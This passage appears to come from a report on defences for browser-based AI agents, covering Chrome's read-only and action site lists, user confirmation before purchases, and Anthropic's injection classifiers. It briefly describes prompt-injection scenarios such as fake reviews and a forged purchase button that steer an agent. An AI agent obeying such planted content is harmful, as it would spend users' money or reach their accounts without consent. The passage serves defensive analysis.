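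Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* describes separate lists of sites that the agent may only read and sites where it may also act. These limits make it harder for a malicious page to send an agent to the user's bank or email. They help less when the attack is on a site the task requires, such as a fake review on the site where the user is shopping.

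Chrome asks the user before making purchases and before using banking or medical sites, according to *Google Explains How Chrome Secures Agentic AI Features With Human Oversight*. This may be Chrome's most useful protection against the forged purchase button, because a user who had only asked for a summary would have a clear reason to refuse. It would help less if the user had asked for a kettle and the agent had chosen the wrong one, unless the dialog named the product, seller and price.

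Anthropic trains Claude to resist injections, runs classifiers and probes alongside it, and blocks browser actions that don't match the user's request. Anthropic nevertheless warns in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that its Chrome extension "still carries inherent risks". OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.
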